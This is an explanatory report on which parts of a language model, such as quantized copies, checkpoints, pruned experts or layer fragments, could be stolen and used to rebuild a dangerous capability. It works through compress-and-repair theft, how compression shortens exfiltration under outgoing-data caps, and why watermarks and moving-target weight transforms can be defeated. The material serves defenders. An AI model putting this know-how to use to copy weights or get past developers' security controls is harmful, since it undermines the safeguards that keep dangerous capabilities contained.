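# Which parts of an AI model are enough to rebuild a dangerous capability

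## What does it mean to rebuild a dangerous capability from part of a model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. What it can do depends almost entirely on its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A current model has billions of them. Someone who copies all the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor it. Training and running a model also produce many smaller objects that someone could copy separately, such as compressed versions, unfinished versions, small add-ons and the answers that customers receive. Each of these is an artifact. People who protect models need to know which artifacts would be enough to rebuild a dangerous capability, one that would materially help someone cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

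### How developers make a model

Few developers disclose how they train their models. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how much data and time each training stage took for a model with 32 billion weights.

Pretraining took most of the training time. A training program cuts web pages, academic papers and computer code into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. Olmo 3's pretraining covered 5.5 trillion tokens and took about 44 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors. Mid-training then replaces the bulk text with a smaller, better selection that is rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning. According to *ReMiT* (2026), the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) usually falls to nearly zero during this stage.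 Olmo 3's mid-training lasted a day and a half. According to *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), mid-training also includes extending how much text a model can take in at once, but the Olmo team did this in a separate stage of about a day.

The pretrained model continues text well but follows instructions unreliably. Fine-tuning trains it further on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and the training program rewards good attempts, such as solutions that pass its checks. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took about nine of the 56 days of Olmo 3's training. At $2 per processor-hour, the whole run would cost $2.75 million, excluding the research behind the training method.

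| Stage | What happens | What someone could copy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Bulk text shapes the weights | Checkpoints: copies of the weights from some point in training |
| Mid-training | Selected text refines them | Later checkpoints, the finished pretrained model |
| Fine-tuning | Example answers change the model's behavior | Fine-tuned weights, or an adapter that holds only the change |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards strengthen successful attempts | More checkpoints, reasoning traces (the steps a model writes before its answer) |
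| Preparation for use | Engineers store each weight with fewer bits (quantization) and may spread the layers over several machines | Compressed copies, single layers |
| Running | The weights turn a prompt into an answer | Activations, logits, text embeddings, steering vectors, answers |

A single training run can leave dozens of checkpoints, or saved copies of the model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) restarted an older, smaller Olmo model from the end of its pretraining and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates during mid-training and every 200 steps during reinforcement learning. The starting checkpoint also contained the optimizer's state, the running averages that a training program keeps for each weight, so the researchers could resume training much as the original developers would have.

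### How a model runs

When a user sends a prompt, the program splits it into tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In the simplest kind of network, a layer computes g(Aa + B), where a is the incoming list, A and B are weights, and g is a fixed nonlinear function. Language models add a step that mixes information between tokens. The numbers passed between layers are called activations. Researchers can average or compare activations to produce a steering vector, a list of numbers that changes the model's behavior when someone adds it to the activations at run time. A text embedding, also derived from a model's activations, is a single vector that represents a whole passage. Companies often store embeddings for search.

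The last layer produces logits, one score for every token the model could write next. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, giving token i a probability of exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. Customers who use a model through an API, the interface a developer offers to other programs, usually receive only the finished text.

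### What a rebuild can aim at

Reconstruction means using an artifact, plus whatever else its holder has, to get a better working model than the holder could otherwise have had. How hard that is depends on what counts as success. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) ranks the possible goals of an attacker who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. The ranking reduces to three aims: the exact parameters, a copy that behaves like the original, and a copy that has one of its abilities.

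An attacker who sees only a model's behavior cannot determine its exact parameters, because different sets of weights can behave identically. In many networks, one can double every weight leading into a neuron and halve every weight leading out of it, or shuffle the order of the neurons, without changing the outputs. (Someone who has copied the files does not face this problem.) Recovering an equivalent set of weights is possible in principle, and Jagielski and colleagues did it for a network with two layers. For language models, *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls complete recovery impractical at billions of parameters, though an attacker may obtain some components.

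A copy that behaves like the original has to reproduce its mistakes as well as its correct answers. Matching the original on every possible input can take an enormous number of queries. Jagielski and colleagues proved that some networks only 30 neurons wide would take on the order of 256^10 queries, roughly 10^24, if each input can take 256 values. They designed those networks to be difficult, so the result describes a worst case and is little evidence about typical models. Matching the original on ordinary inputs is much easier.

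Recovering one ability is easier still, because the copy doesn't have to make the same mistakes as the original and may even do better. *JudgeStealer* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) copied only the ability of large models to grade other models' answers, and the copies reached up to 87% accuracy at picking the better of two answers. Misuse mostly calls for this third aim, because a person planning a cyberattack doesn't need a copy that translates like the original or repeats its errors in arithmetic.

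### Measuring how much comes back

A rebuilt model's score means little without two others beside it: what the original scores, and what the holder could have reached without the artifact. The measure that combines them is

gap recovered = (rebuilt − available without the artifact) / (original − available without the artifact).

Suppose a freely available model scores 20 on a test, the original scores 70, and the rebuilt model scores 40. The rebuilt model gained 20 of the 50 points between the other two, so the gap recovered is 20/50, or 0.4. A value of 0 means the artifact added nothing, and 1 means the rebuilt model scores the same as the original.

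The formula comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI paper on a different problem. It measured how much of a strong model's full ability came through when the model was trained on answers from a much weaker one. With GPT-4 as the student and a GPT-2-level model as the teacher, about half came through on language tasks, and nearly 80% with a better training method. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) later applied the measure to a dangerous capability and found that training on a stronger model's answers recovered about 40% of the gap.

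The fraction stops making sense when the weaker model already beats the supposed ceiling, as happened in the experiments of *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024). When the gap is small, a point or two of noise can also change the fraction widely. Nor does the fraction account for the score at which a task becomes feasible. A rebuild that moves from 20 to 40 and recovers 0.4 of the gap has no practical use if the task becomes feasible at 60, but gives an attacker everything they need if the threshold is 35.

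### What the holder must add

Most artifacts do nothing alone. The holder has to supply the complement, which may be a base model, data, computing power or skill. For example, an adapter is a small set of added weights that changes how a larger model, called the base model, behaves without altering that model's own weights. The adapter is useless to a person who has no model. A person who has the same base model can load the adapter and get the fine-tuned model back. With a different base model, the result is hard to predict. The adapter may not fit, and even if its dimensions match, the order of neurons in a network is arbitrary, so a change meant for one neuron may affect another with an unrelated role.

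Text answers from an API can serve as training examples for almost any model. The complement is then a reasonably good model to train, the computing power to train it, and suitable questions. Public data can also provide much of what is needed. For example, Jagielski and colleagues attacked an image classifier that its owner had trained on a billion private images, drawing on a public collection of 1.3 million images for their queries.

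Whether an artifact is "enough" depends on who holds it. An adapter is close to a complete capability if anyone can download the model it modifies, but it is nearly useless to an outsider if that model is secret.

### Why artifacts lose value

The score "available without the artifact" keeps rising because developers release new open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In the example above, a new free model that scores 35 cuts the gap recovered from 0.4 to 5/35, or about 0.14, although the rebuilt model is as capable as before. Once free models reach 40, the artifact adds nothing unless its holder can combine it with one of the newer models. Combining them is plausible if the artifact is a collection of answers, but much less so if it is an adapter tied to an old base model.

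How fast this happens depends on how far open-weight models trail proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a public proprietary model first reached each open-weight model's score on a general index of model ability. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached those scores even earlier with models they kept private.

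The lag appears to be longer for cyberattack skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open-weight models in mid-2026, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them 4 to 7 months behind, compared with a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reached a similar figure with a separate index. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because public questions end up in training data. If the lag holds, an artifact good enough to restore a frontier model completely would probably keep its advantage over free downloads for three to ten months. The advantage could last longer for a particular dangerous capability, since a model can catch up on a general index without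 catching up on that capability.

### Knowledge, skill and readiness

A capability includes knowledge, skill and readiness, and an artifact may carry one without the others. Knowledge is the stored facts, and skill is the ability to do something with them. In experiments that *Physics of Language Models* (2026) draws on, models that could flexibly recall facts still struggled to compare or classify them unless they first wrote the facts down. Readiness is whether the model uses its knowledge and skill when asked. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its readiness but may leave its knowledge and skill in place. AISI regards such training as often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights, and refusals barely hindered its own tests of open-weight models.

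Researchers disagree about how much skill the late stages of training create. In the experiments in *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning mostly selected and refined reasoning patterns the model had learned in pretraining, and no new patterns appeared. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) cites work on both sides, including studies that report qualitatively new behavior. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) frames the dispute as a distinction between raising the likelihood of behavior the model could already produce and extending the range of behavior it can produce.

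Which parts of a model most need guarding depends on whether late training mainly brings out abilities the model already has or creates new ones. If it mainly brings out existing abilities, an early checkpoint contains most of the dangerous capability, and an adapter or steering vector mainly brings out abilities in a model that its holder must already have. If late training creates new abilities, these small artifacts contain more of the capability themselves. Current evidence leans toward the first view, though *Physics of Language Models* also cites work in which prolonged reinforcement learning expanded what a model could do.

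### Testing by proxy

Evaluators can't measure a dangerous capability by letting a model cause harm, so they use substitutes. AISI gives models short cybersecurity problems at four levels of difficulty and simulated networks to break into. Attacking one of these networks takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The networks have no active defenders, so a model that succeeds there might still fail against a well-protected company. AISI also warns against using its cyber results to draw conclusions about other capabilities.

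Most experiments on partial artifacts use even more distant substitutes, such as school mathematics and multiple-choice questions. These tests show whether a rebuilt model works at all, and one that cannot do arithmetic is unlikely to be able to plan an intrusion. But a model's score in one field can be a poor guide to its ability in another. Of the dozen larger pretrained models that Ettinger and colleagues compared, Seed 36B came last in mathematics, with 15.3, and first in both programming and multiple-choice science. The format of the mathematics test may partly explain the low score, which would be another reason not to judge a model's other abilities by it. Multiple-choice tests also require a model only to recognize an answer, while a real task requires it to produce one, and blind guessing among four options already earns 25% on average.

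A small drop in a model's accuracy can barely affect its scores on short tests but greatly reduce its success on long tasks. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and any single error makes the task fail, it finishes a 32-step task in about 72% of attempts. At 95% accuracy per step, that falls to 19%. A slightly damaged copy could therefore do almost as well as the original on single questions but fail at the long tasks that make the original dangerous.

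Tests can also miss real differences. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) proves that if a model improves only at difficulty levels where the benchmark has no questions, repeated runs will never reveal the improvement. The same should hold for an ability lost in a rebuild. Grading adds further errors, even when the test covers the dangerous subject itself. When Kaunismaa and colleagues planted realistic mistakes in technical answers, a grader that counted expected keywords marked down only 10.5% of them, and a more careful comparison with reference answers still missed about half.

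## How small can a copy of the weights be and still work?

A model with one trillion weights takes up 2 TB at 16 bits per weight, a common precision for training. At 4 bits per weight it fits into 500 GB, and at 1.15 bits into about 144 GB, which is less than many phones can hold. The smaller files only approximate the original weights. Whether an approximation is good enough depends on the model's size and what its holder wants to do with it.

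### Rounding the weights

Quantization replaces each weight with a number from a short list. *ThinkBit* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) uses a format that stores one small integer for each weight and one 16-bit scale for each group of 128 weights. To run the model, the program multiplies every integer by its group's scale.

In an example group of four weights, the quantizer divides each weight by the scale and rounds the result to the nearest available integer. A 4-bit integer can take 16 values, from −8 to 7, and a 2-bit integer can take four, from −2 to 1.

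| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.43 | −0.13 | 0.05 | −0.56 |
| 4-bit integer (scale 0.08) | 5 | −2 | 1 | −7 |
| Rebuilt from 4 bits | 0.40 | −0.16 | 0.08 | −0.56 |
| 2-bit integer (scale 0.28) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Rebuilt from 2 bits | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | −0.56 |

At 4 bits, every weight stays within 0.03 of its original value. At 2 bits, two of the weights round to zero and another shrinks by about a third.

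A 16-bit scale shared by 128 weights adds 0.125 bits to each, so the 2-bit format takes up 2.125 bits per weight. Labels on published files can understate the size by much more. Sukthanker and Cameron found that "2-bit" downloads of a model with 1.7 billion weights used 2.82 to 3.62 bits per weight, because their makers keep sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. Dividing the size of the whole file by the number of weights gives a fairer comparison than the label.

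Good quantizers also choose integers whose rounding errors partly cancel, and they can tune the scales afterwards. In the *ThinkBit* experiments, tuning the scales and a few other numbers, together less than 1% of the model, raised the quantized model's score on the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems from 14.8 to 47.5. The original model scored 91.2. The tuning changed none of the stored integers, so some of the ability that seemed lost was still in the file.

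Codebook quantization, also called vector quantization, rounds several weights at once. A clustering program finds patterns that recur in a layer and lists them in a codebook, and the file records which pattern is nearest to each group of weights. If the codebook contains the pattern (0.40, −0.20, 0.10, −0.50), it can stand for the four weights above. With K patterns of d weights each, the copy takes log2(K)/d bits per weight, plus the codebook itself. A choice among 256 patterns takes 8 bits, so patterns of four weights use 2 bits per weight and patterns of sixteen use half a bit. A second codebook can encode the remaining errors (here 0.03, 0.07, −0.05 and −0.06), which makes the copy more accurate but the file larger.

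### Many models already come at 4 bits

Developers quantize models to save memory. Red Hat's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025), a version of a one-trillion-weight model, takes about 75% less disk space than the 16-bit original. According to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and a DeepSeek release store most of their weights at 4 bits and keep the more sensitive parts at higher precision.

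Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion weights. According to its model card, training simulated 4-bit rounding from fine-tuning onward, so the model adapted to the errors. *Kimi K3 GGUF*, by hudabey, points out that there is no more precise public version to compare it with. Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, against 88.0 for Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks, it scored 67.5, against 70.0 and 73.0 for the other two. So a model stored at 4 bits per weight can perform close to the frontier of mid-2026.

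Compressing a model from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 makes the file 14 times smaller, but a thief who starts with a 4-bit copy can make it only about 3.5 times smaller by compressing it to the same level.

### What smaller copies lose

On most reasoning tests, 4-bit copies score nearly as well as the originals, and larger models lose less accuracy from rounding. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) compared several rounding methods on mathematics, code and science questions. With GPTQ, a common method, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights averaged 74.8 at 16 bits, 74.6 at 4 bits and 74.7 at 3 bits, while a 4-billion-weight model fell from 72.5 to 71.6 and then 67.1. Each test had at most 100 questions, so differences of a point or two are probably noise. At 3 bits, another method, AWQ, lowered the small model's score to 45.7 and made it write nearly four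 times as much reasoning, so the smaller file could be slower to use. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) also found that 3-bit AWQ cut a 1.5-billion-weight model's MATH-500 accuracy from 85.6% to 47.0%, but lowered a 14-billion-weight model's accuracy by only 4% on average.

Plain rounding to fewer than 3 bits per weight ruins small models. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) rounded four models of up to 4 billion weights to 2.79 and 1.88 bits per weight, and the rounded models solved almost no mathematics or programming problems. Retraining them to imitate the originals brought back 82% of the original score on short questions but only 35% on MATH-500. A slightly wrong word becomes part of the input for the next word, so errors build up over a long answer, and the models often ended up repeating themselves. Retraining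 them on their own attempts, with corrections from the originals, raised the share recovered on MATH-500 to 70%.

Sukthanker and Cameron combined careful rounding of the weights with retraining on complete worked solutions. Their results show how much size helps. AIME is a harder mathematics contest.

| Model | Bits per parameter | File size | MATH-500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16 | 3.44 GB | 91.2 | 41.4 |
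| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.42 | 0.52 GB | 73.0 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 | 16.4 GB | 96.9 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.03 | 2.08 GB | 92.2 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 16 | 29.5 GB | 97.5 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.03 | 3.74 GB | 94.8 | 57.7 |

Both teams used the original model as a teacher during retraining. A thief who has only the compressed file couldn't do this, so these scores probably overstate what the thief could restore.

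Compressing the weights hurts performance on long tasks before it hurts performance on short ones. *NariQ* (2026) cites results for a copy of Qwen3.8-27B at 3 bits per weight, which scored 96.9% on AIME, against 97.7% for the original, but fully solved 63% as many DeepSWE tasks. Each DeepSWE task takes an agent about 150 tool calls. If errors are independent, an extra 0.3% chance of failure at each call would explain the whole drop. A copy at about 4 bits per weight solved at least as many DeepSWE tasks as the original.

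Other tests of agents at 4 bits are less reassuring than their overall scores suggest. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) found no statistically significant loss in four coding agents, but the best of the four solved only 14% of the problems at full precision, which leaves little room to detect a decline. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), a 4-bit agent kept its overall score on a telecom support test while the share of its tool calls that named a nonexistent tool rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The test allows ten failed calls per attempt, but a company watching its network for intruders might stop an agent after fewer.

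The loss in performance also varies widely between models. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) measured average drops of 1.8% to 6.9% for three 4-bit methods. On one test of finding facts in long multilingual texts, one of these methods lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by 59% but did not lower Qwen 2.5 72B's. A defender therefore can't assume that a 4-bit copy of a particular model still works, or that it doesn't, without testing it.

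These experiments provide little direct evidence about dangerous capabilities. The closest is *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), which covers security work. It cites earlier research in which 4-bit rounding reduced agents' performance by 1% to 3% on tool use but by 10% to 15% on real-world applications. If compression also degrades long tasks first for dangerous capabilities, compressed models are a bigger worry for biological knowledge, which short answers can convey, than for autonomous hacking. But compression can damage short answers too in small models. Quantization can also restore knowledge that a developer has trained a model to forget.

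### Compressing first and repairing later

Most quantization research assumes that someone wants to run the compressed model as it is. A thief can instead unpack the file to its full size and spend time repairing the result. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much further the weights can be compressed when this is an option, in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*.

Researchers compressed open-weight Qwen2 models with codebooks, using one to four further rounds to encode the remaining errors. They then rebuilt the full set of weights and trained it briefly on public web text and example instructions. They retrained the smaller model on 1 billion tokens, about 0.014% of the 7 trillion used in its pretraining, and the larger one on 50 million.

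| Model | Retraining | Bits per parameter | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | None (original) | 16 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1 billion tokens | 2.03 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1 billion tokens | 1.15 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1 billion tokens | 0.58 | 48.4 |
| Random weights, same design | 1 billion tokens | n/a | 25.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | None (original) | 16 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 50 million tokens | 3.01 | 65.5 |
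| Qwen2-7B | 50 million tokens | 2.26 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 50 million tokens | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| Random weights, same design | 50 million tokens | n/a | 27.4 |

(The row labels in the paper's own table appear to be reversed, with the smallest files under "low compression". The figures here follow the bits per parameter.)

In the random-weights rows, a model that started from random numbers and received the same retraining scored about as well as guessing. Retraining alone therefore could not have taught the smaller model the answers, and the knowledge behind its score of 54.9 must have come from the compressed copy. The thief has to add only public text and a small amount of computing power.

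The method matters most at very small sizes. AQLM, a leading codebook method for models that must stay fast to run, scored only 23.5 on the smaller model at 1.15 bits. The two methods tied on the larger model at 3 bits.

### Is 16 to 100 times compression realistic?

The paper claims that attackers could compress models 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs". Its best complete result uses 1.15 bits per weight instead of 16, which makes the model about 14 times smaller, a little short of the low end of that range. The copy with 0.58 bits per weight is 28 times smaller than the original and lost 8 points on MMLU.

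Even the 14-fold result probably looks better than it is, because compression lowers scores least on tests like MMLU. Sukthanker and Cameron built several 2-bit versions of one model. The versions' average scores on seven standard short-answer tests differed by about a point, but their MATH-500 scores ranged from 28.4 to 43.0. Brown and colleagues also measured how well their copies predicted ordinary web text. At 1.15 bits the loss rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token fell by about a third. The 2.03-bit copy went through the same retraining and reached 3.33, so the retraining doesn't explain the rise. Brown and colleagues did not test long reasoning or agent tasks.

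The larger model's results are weaker still. Its 1.5-bit copy scored 48.5, while the uncompressed Qwen2-1.5B scored 56.5 and is free to download, so a thief would have been better off with that. More retraining would probably have improved the copy, since the larger model received a twentieth as much as the smaller one, but the size of the improvement is unknown.

Support for compression near 100 times comes from Brown and colleagues, who report that the weights of Llama-3-70B could shrink to 0.1 bits each, or 160 times, with very little error. But they measured only the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights, and did not test the compressed model. That difference is a poor guide to ability. When Sukthanker and Cameron tuned the scales of their model, the relative error in its weights barely changed (0.386 before, 0.393 after), while its MATH-500 score more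 than tripled.

Theory also gives a reason for doubt. For independent, normally distributed numbers, the best possible code with R bits per number leaves an error of 2^(−2R) times their variance, which is 0.4% at 4 bits and 87% at 0.1 bits. A real model's weights aren't independent, so a code can do better by exploiting regularities among them, but it would need to find a huge amount of regularity to be accurate at 0.1 bits. A simpler explanation for the low figure may be that the weights of large models tend to be small numbers, so any error in them is small in absolute terms.

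The evidence supports shrinking the weights about 14 times, but only for one small model, Qwen2-1.5B, on one lenient test. Larger models tolerate rounding better, so a frontier model might withstand more compression. Defenders have reason to plan for copies near 1 bit per weight, but copies at 0.1 bits per weight remain speculative.

### The Mistral leak

In January 2024, a quantized model called Miqu-1-70B appeared on the message board 4chan. Some users guessed it came from Mistral, a French AI company. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this on January 31 in a post reproduced by Dataconomy, writing that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". Mistral had built the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2 so the company could start working with a few customers quickly, as VentureBeat's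 *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* also reports.

In users' first tests, the copy matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, on most tasks, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. On some it beat Mistral Medium, a stronger model whose weights the company had not released, and on one it came second only to GPT-4. These enthusiasts tested the copy informally and did not test for dangerous capabilities, but their results show that a quantized leak can be useful immediately, without the original weights or any repair.

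The copy also reached Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In a thread there titled *Ethical issue(s)*, users argued about whether it should stay. One user thought that Mistral didn't seem to mind, and that nobody could take back a model people had already seen. At 4 bits per weight, a model of this size needs about 35 GB.

### Limits on outgoing data

A server that answers questions needs to send out far less data than it stores. A developer can therefore cap its outgoing traffic near the level that customers need, so that copying the weights would take a long time. Brown and colleagues credit the proposal to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who described it in 2024. The protection it gives depends on the size of the smallest useful copy, because

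days needed = size of the compressed copy / data an intruder can send out per day.

If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing the intruder each day, the chance that the theft goes unnoticed for T days is (1 − p)^T. Suppose p is 1% and the intruder can send out 10 GB a day within the cap. For a model with a trillion weights, stealing the 2 TB version takes 200 days and goes unnoticed 13% of the time. Stealing the 500 GB version takes 50 days and goes unnoticed 61% of the time, and stealing a 144 GB version takes about two weeks and goes unnoticed 87% of the time. A cap that looks safe for the stored file may therefore be far too loose for a compressed copy.

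Brown and colleagues estimate that compression could cut the time needed to steal a model of GPT-4's assumed size from months to days. They assume 32-fold compression, or half a bit per weight, which is even less than the copy that lost 8 points on MMLU used. They also assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day, whatever the intruder does. Compression would shorten the theft, but the number of days depends on guesses.

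Caps on outgoing data work best when legitimate traffic is small. By the paper's estimates, ten pages of text take up 240,000 bits and half an hour of video takes up 9 billion. A service that produces video therefore needs a much higher cap, unless the developer keeps the language model on separate machines that send out only text. Compressing the answers can lower the cap further. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) shrank answers to about 3% of their original size by asking the model for a shorter version and then compressing it.

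A cap on a server's traffic doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a storage device, and it would not have stopped the Mistral leak, because the customer already had the model. It gives weak protection to small models and small artifacts such as adapters, which may fit within an ordinary day's traffic. It also can't stop anyone from learning from the model's answers, since the server has to send those to users.

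### Resisting compression and marking the weights

Brown and colleagues tested a scheme that regularly transforms the weights so that stolen fragments don't fit together, as well as two other defenses that change the weights themselves.

One defense is meant to make the weights harder to compress. Codebooks save space by exploiting recurring patterns, so researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100 million tokens with a penalty for correlations between the rows of each weight matrix. The model then needed 3% to 10% more bits for the same accuracy. At that rate, a 144 GB copy would grow to between 148 and 158 GB, and the two-week theft in the example above would take at most a day and a half longer, which is too little to rely on.

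The other defense is a watermark, a hidden signature in the weights that can show where a stolen model came from. The signature holds 128 bits and can record the time and the server. An error-correcting code lengthens it to 511 bits so it stays readable if some bits flip. The program stores these bits as tiny changes to many weights in one layer, following a secret pattern. To read the signature, the owner checks how strongly the weights correlate with the pattern. Adding the signature took a tenth of a second on one graphics processor. After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and the error correction recovered the whole signature.

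That is a mild test. The compress-and-repair method in the same paper uses up to 1 billion tokens, about 800 times as many, and the team did not check whether the watermark survives that method or deliberate attempts to remove it. The watermark may well survive rounding, because the owner reads it from many weights together, but this needs an experiment.

Even a durable watermark only helps after the theft. A developer could use it to identify which server or customer a copy came from, but only if they can get the copy's weights. Mistral's leaked model was public, so anyone could inspect it, but a thief could keep a stolen model on private machines, where the owner can't read the watermark.

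## What can be done with only some of the layers?

A thief could end up with exact copies of only some of a model's weights, for example because a transfer broke off or the developer kept part of the model on separate hardware. Unlike a compressed copy, which approximates every weight, this fragment lacks some weights entirely. Its usefulness depends on which weights are missing and what the thief can replace them with.

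### Removing experts

Many large models use a design called mixture of experts. Each layer holds many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Engineers who want a smaller model can delete some experts and run the rest.

Researchers usually choose which experts to delete by running the model on sample text and measuring how much each expert contributes. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) reports that scores peaked with about three quarters of the experts kept, still matched the original model's with about half, and fell more steeply below that. The models were already quantized to 4 bits per weight, so deleting experts shrank them further.

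*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reported less favorable results after removing individual neurons instead of whole experts from six models. With half of the neurons left, four models kept 83% to 88% of their original scores, but GLM-4.7 kept 66% and Qwen3 only 61%. Qwen3 kept 77% when whole experts were deleted with REAP, an established method, but REAP preserved the model's ability to generate text at the expense of question answering. These percentages are shares of the original score, not of the gap recovered, so a copy that keeps 85% may still be worse than a free model.

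Removing half of the neurons cut memory use to 61% of the original on average. In the earlier example of a thief who can send out 10 GB a day, a 500 GB copy would shrink to about 305 GB. The theft would take 30 days instead of 50, and its chance of going unnoticed would rise from 61% to 74%. Compressing the model to about 1 bit per weight would help the thief much more and may reduce performance less.

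Repairing a pruned model can take little work. Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, kept the set of experts that best reproduced each layer's original output, then slightly adjusted the remaining experts' weights. On mathematics and code, this raised accuracy by up to 15 points over the best earlier methods for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights, and by almost as much for one with 235 billion. Experts also work in combination, so judging each one separately can lead to removing the wrong ones. Alex M. (2026), in *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, accounted for these combinations when deleting half the experts from models of up to 122 billion weights. The improvement over other methods was largest on agent tasks, which suggests that careless pruning, like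 heavy quantization, harms those tasks most.

All these researchers had the complete model when they decided what to remove. An intruder who can run programs on the developer's server might be able to choose as carefully, but a thief whose transfer breaks off can't choose which parts arrive. This difference could be decisive, because a few experts matter far more than the rest. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) compares the effect of removing different sets of three experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has thousands. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step (lower is better), was 59.9 without three particular experts in the early layers, compared with 8.7 without three others in the last layer. A thief who held a random half of the experts would have only about a one-in-eight chance of having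 all three important ones.

The location of these experts varies between models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B they are all near the input, but in DeepSeek-R1 they are spread between layers 8 and 35. So a defender can't assume that protecting a fixed set of early layers will protect all of these experts.

There is also no good evidence that a defender could guard only the experts that hold dangerous knowledge. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* found that every subject area tolerated about the same amount of pruning, as one would expect if the experts were broadly redundant. But the researchers chose experts using general text, which favors generalists, and they note that specialized text might reveal more distinct roles. None of these experiments tested biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the closest task they tested was agentic coding.

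### Fragments stolen at different times

If a thief copies a model slowly, they collect its pieces over days or weeks. Developers could exploit this by regularly changing the weights without changing the model's behavior, so that pieces copied before and after a change don't work together. Brown and colleagues tested this moving-target scheme alongside their watermark.

The scheme relies on different weights being able to give the same result. An attention layer, the part that mixes information between tokens, compares tokens using a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, and the comparison depends only on the product W_Qᵀ W_K. The server can multiply W_Q by an invertible matrix and W_K by the transpose of that matrix's inverse without changing the product. With single numbers, 6 × 2 could become 3 × 4, since both equal 12. Combining the query matrix from the first version with the key matrix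 from the second would give 6 × 4, which is 24 instead of 12.

The scheme is weak because the product itself never changes, which gives a thief a fixed reference for lining up the pieces. Brown and colleagues conclude that the scheme isn't enough by itself. They also tried adding irregular noise to the weights. This made the alignment error nearly 50% larger and lowered the score on the MMLU knowledge test by 6%, but they expect a skilled attacker to filter such noise out.

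Aligning the layers doesn't by itself produce a working model. The team placed one aligned layer from Qwen2.5-1.5B in the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained only the matrices that connect the two. The combined model regained its MMLU performance within tens of training steps. Relearning all the layers of the larger model together was much harder.

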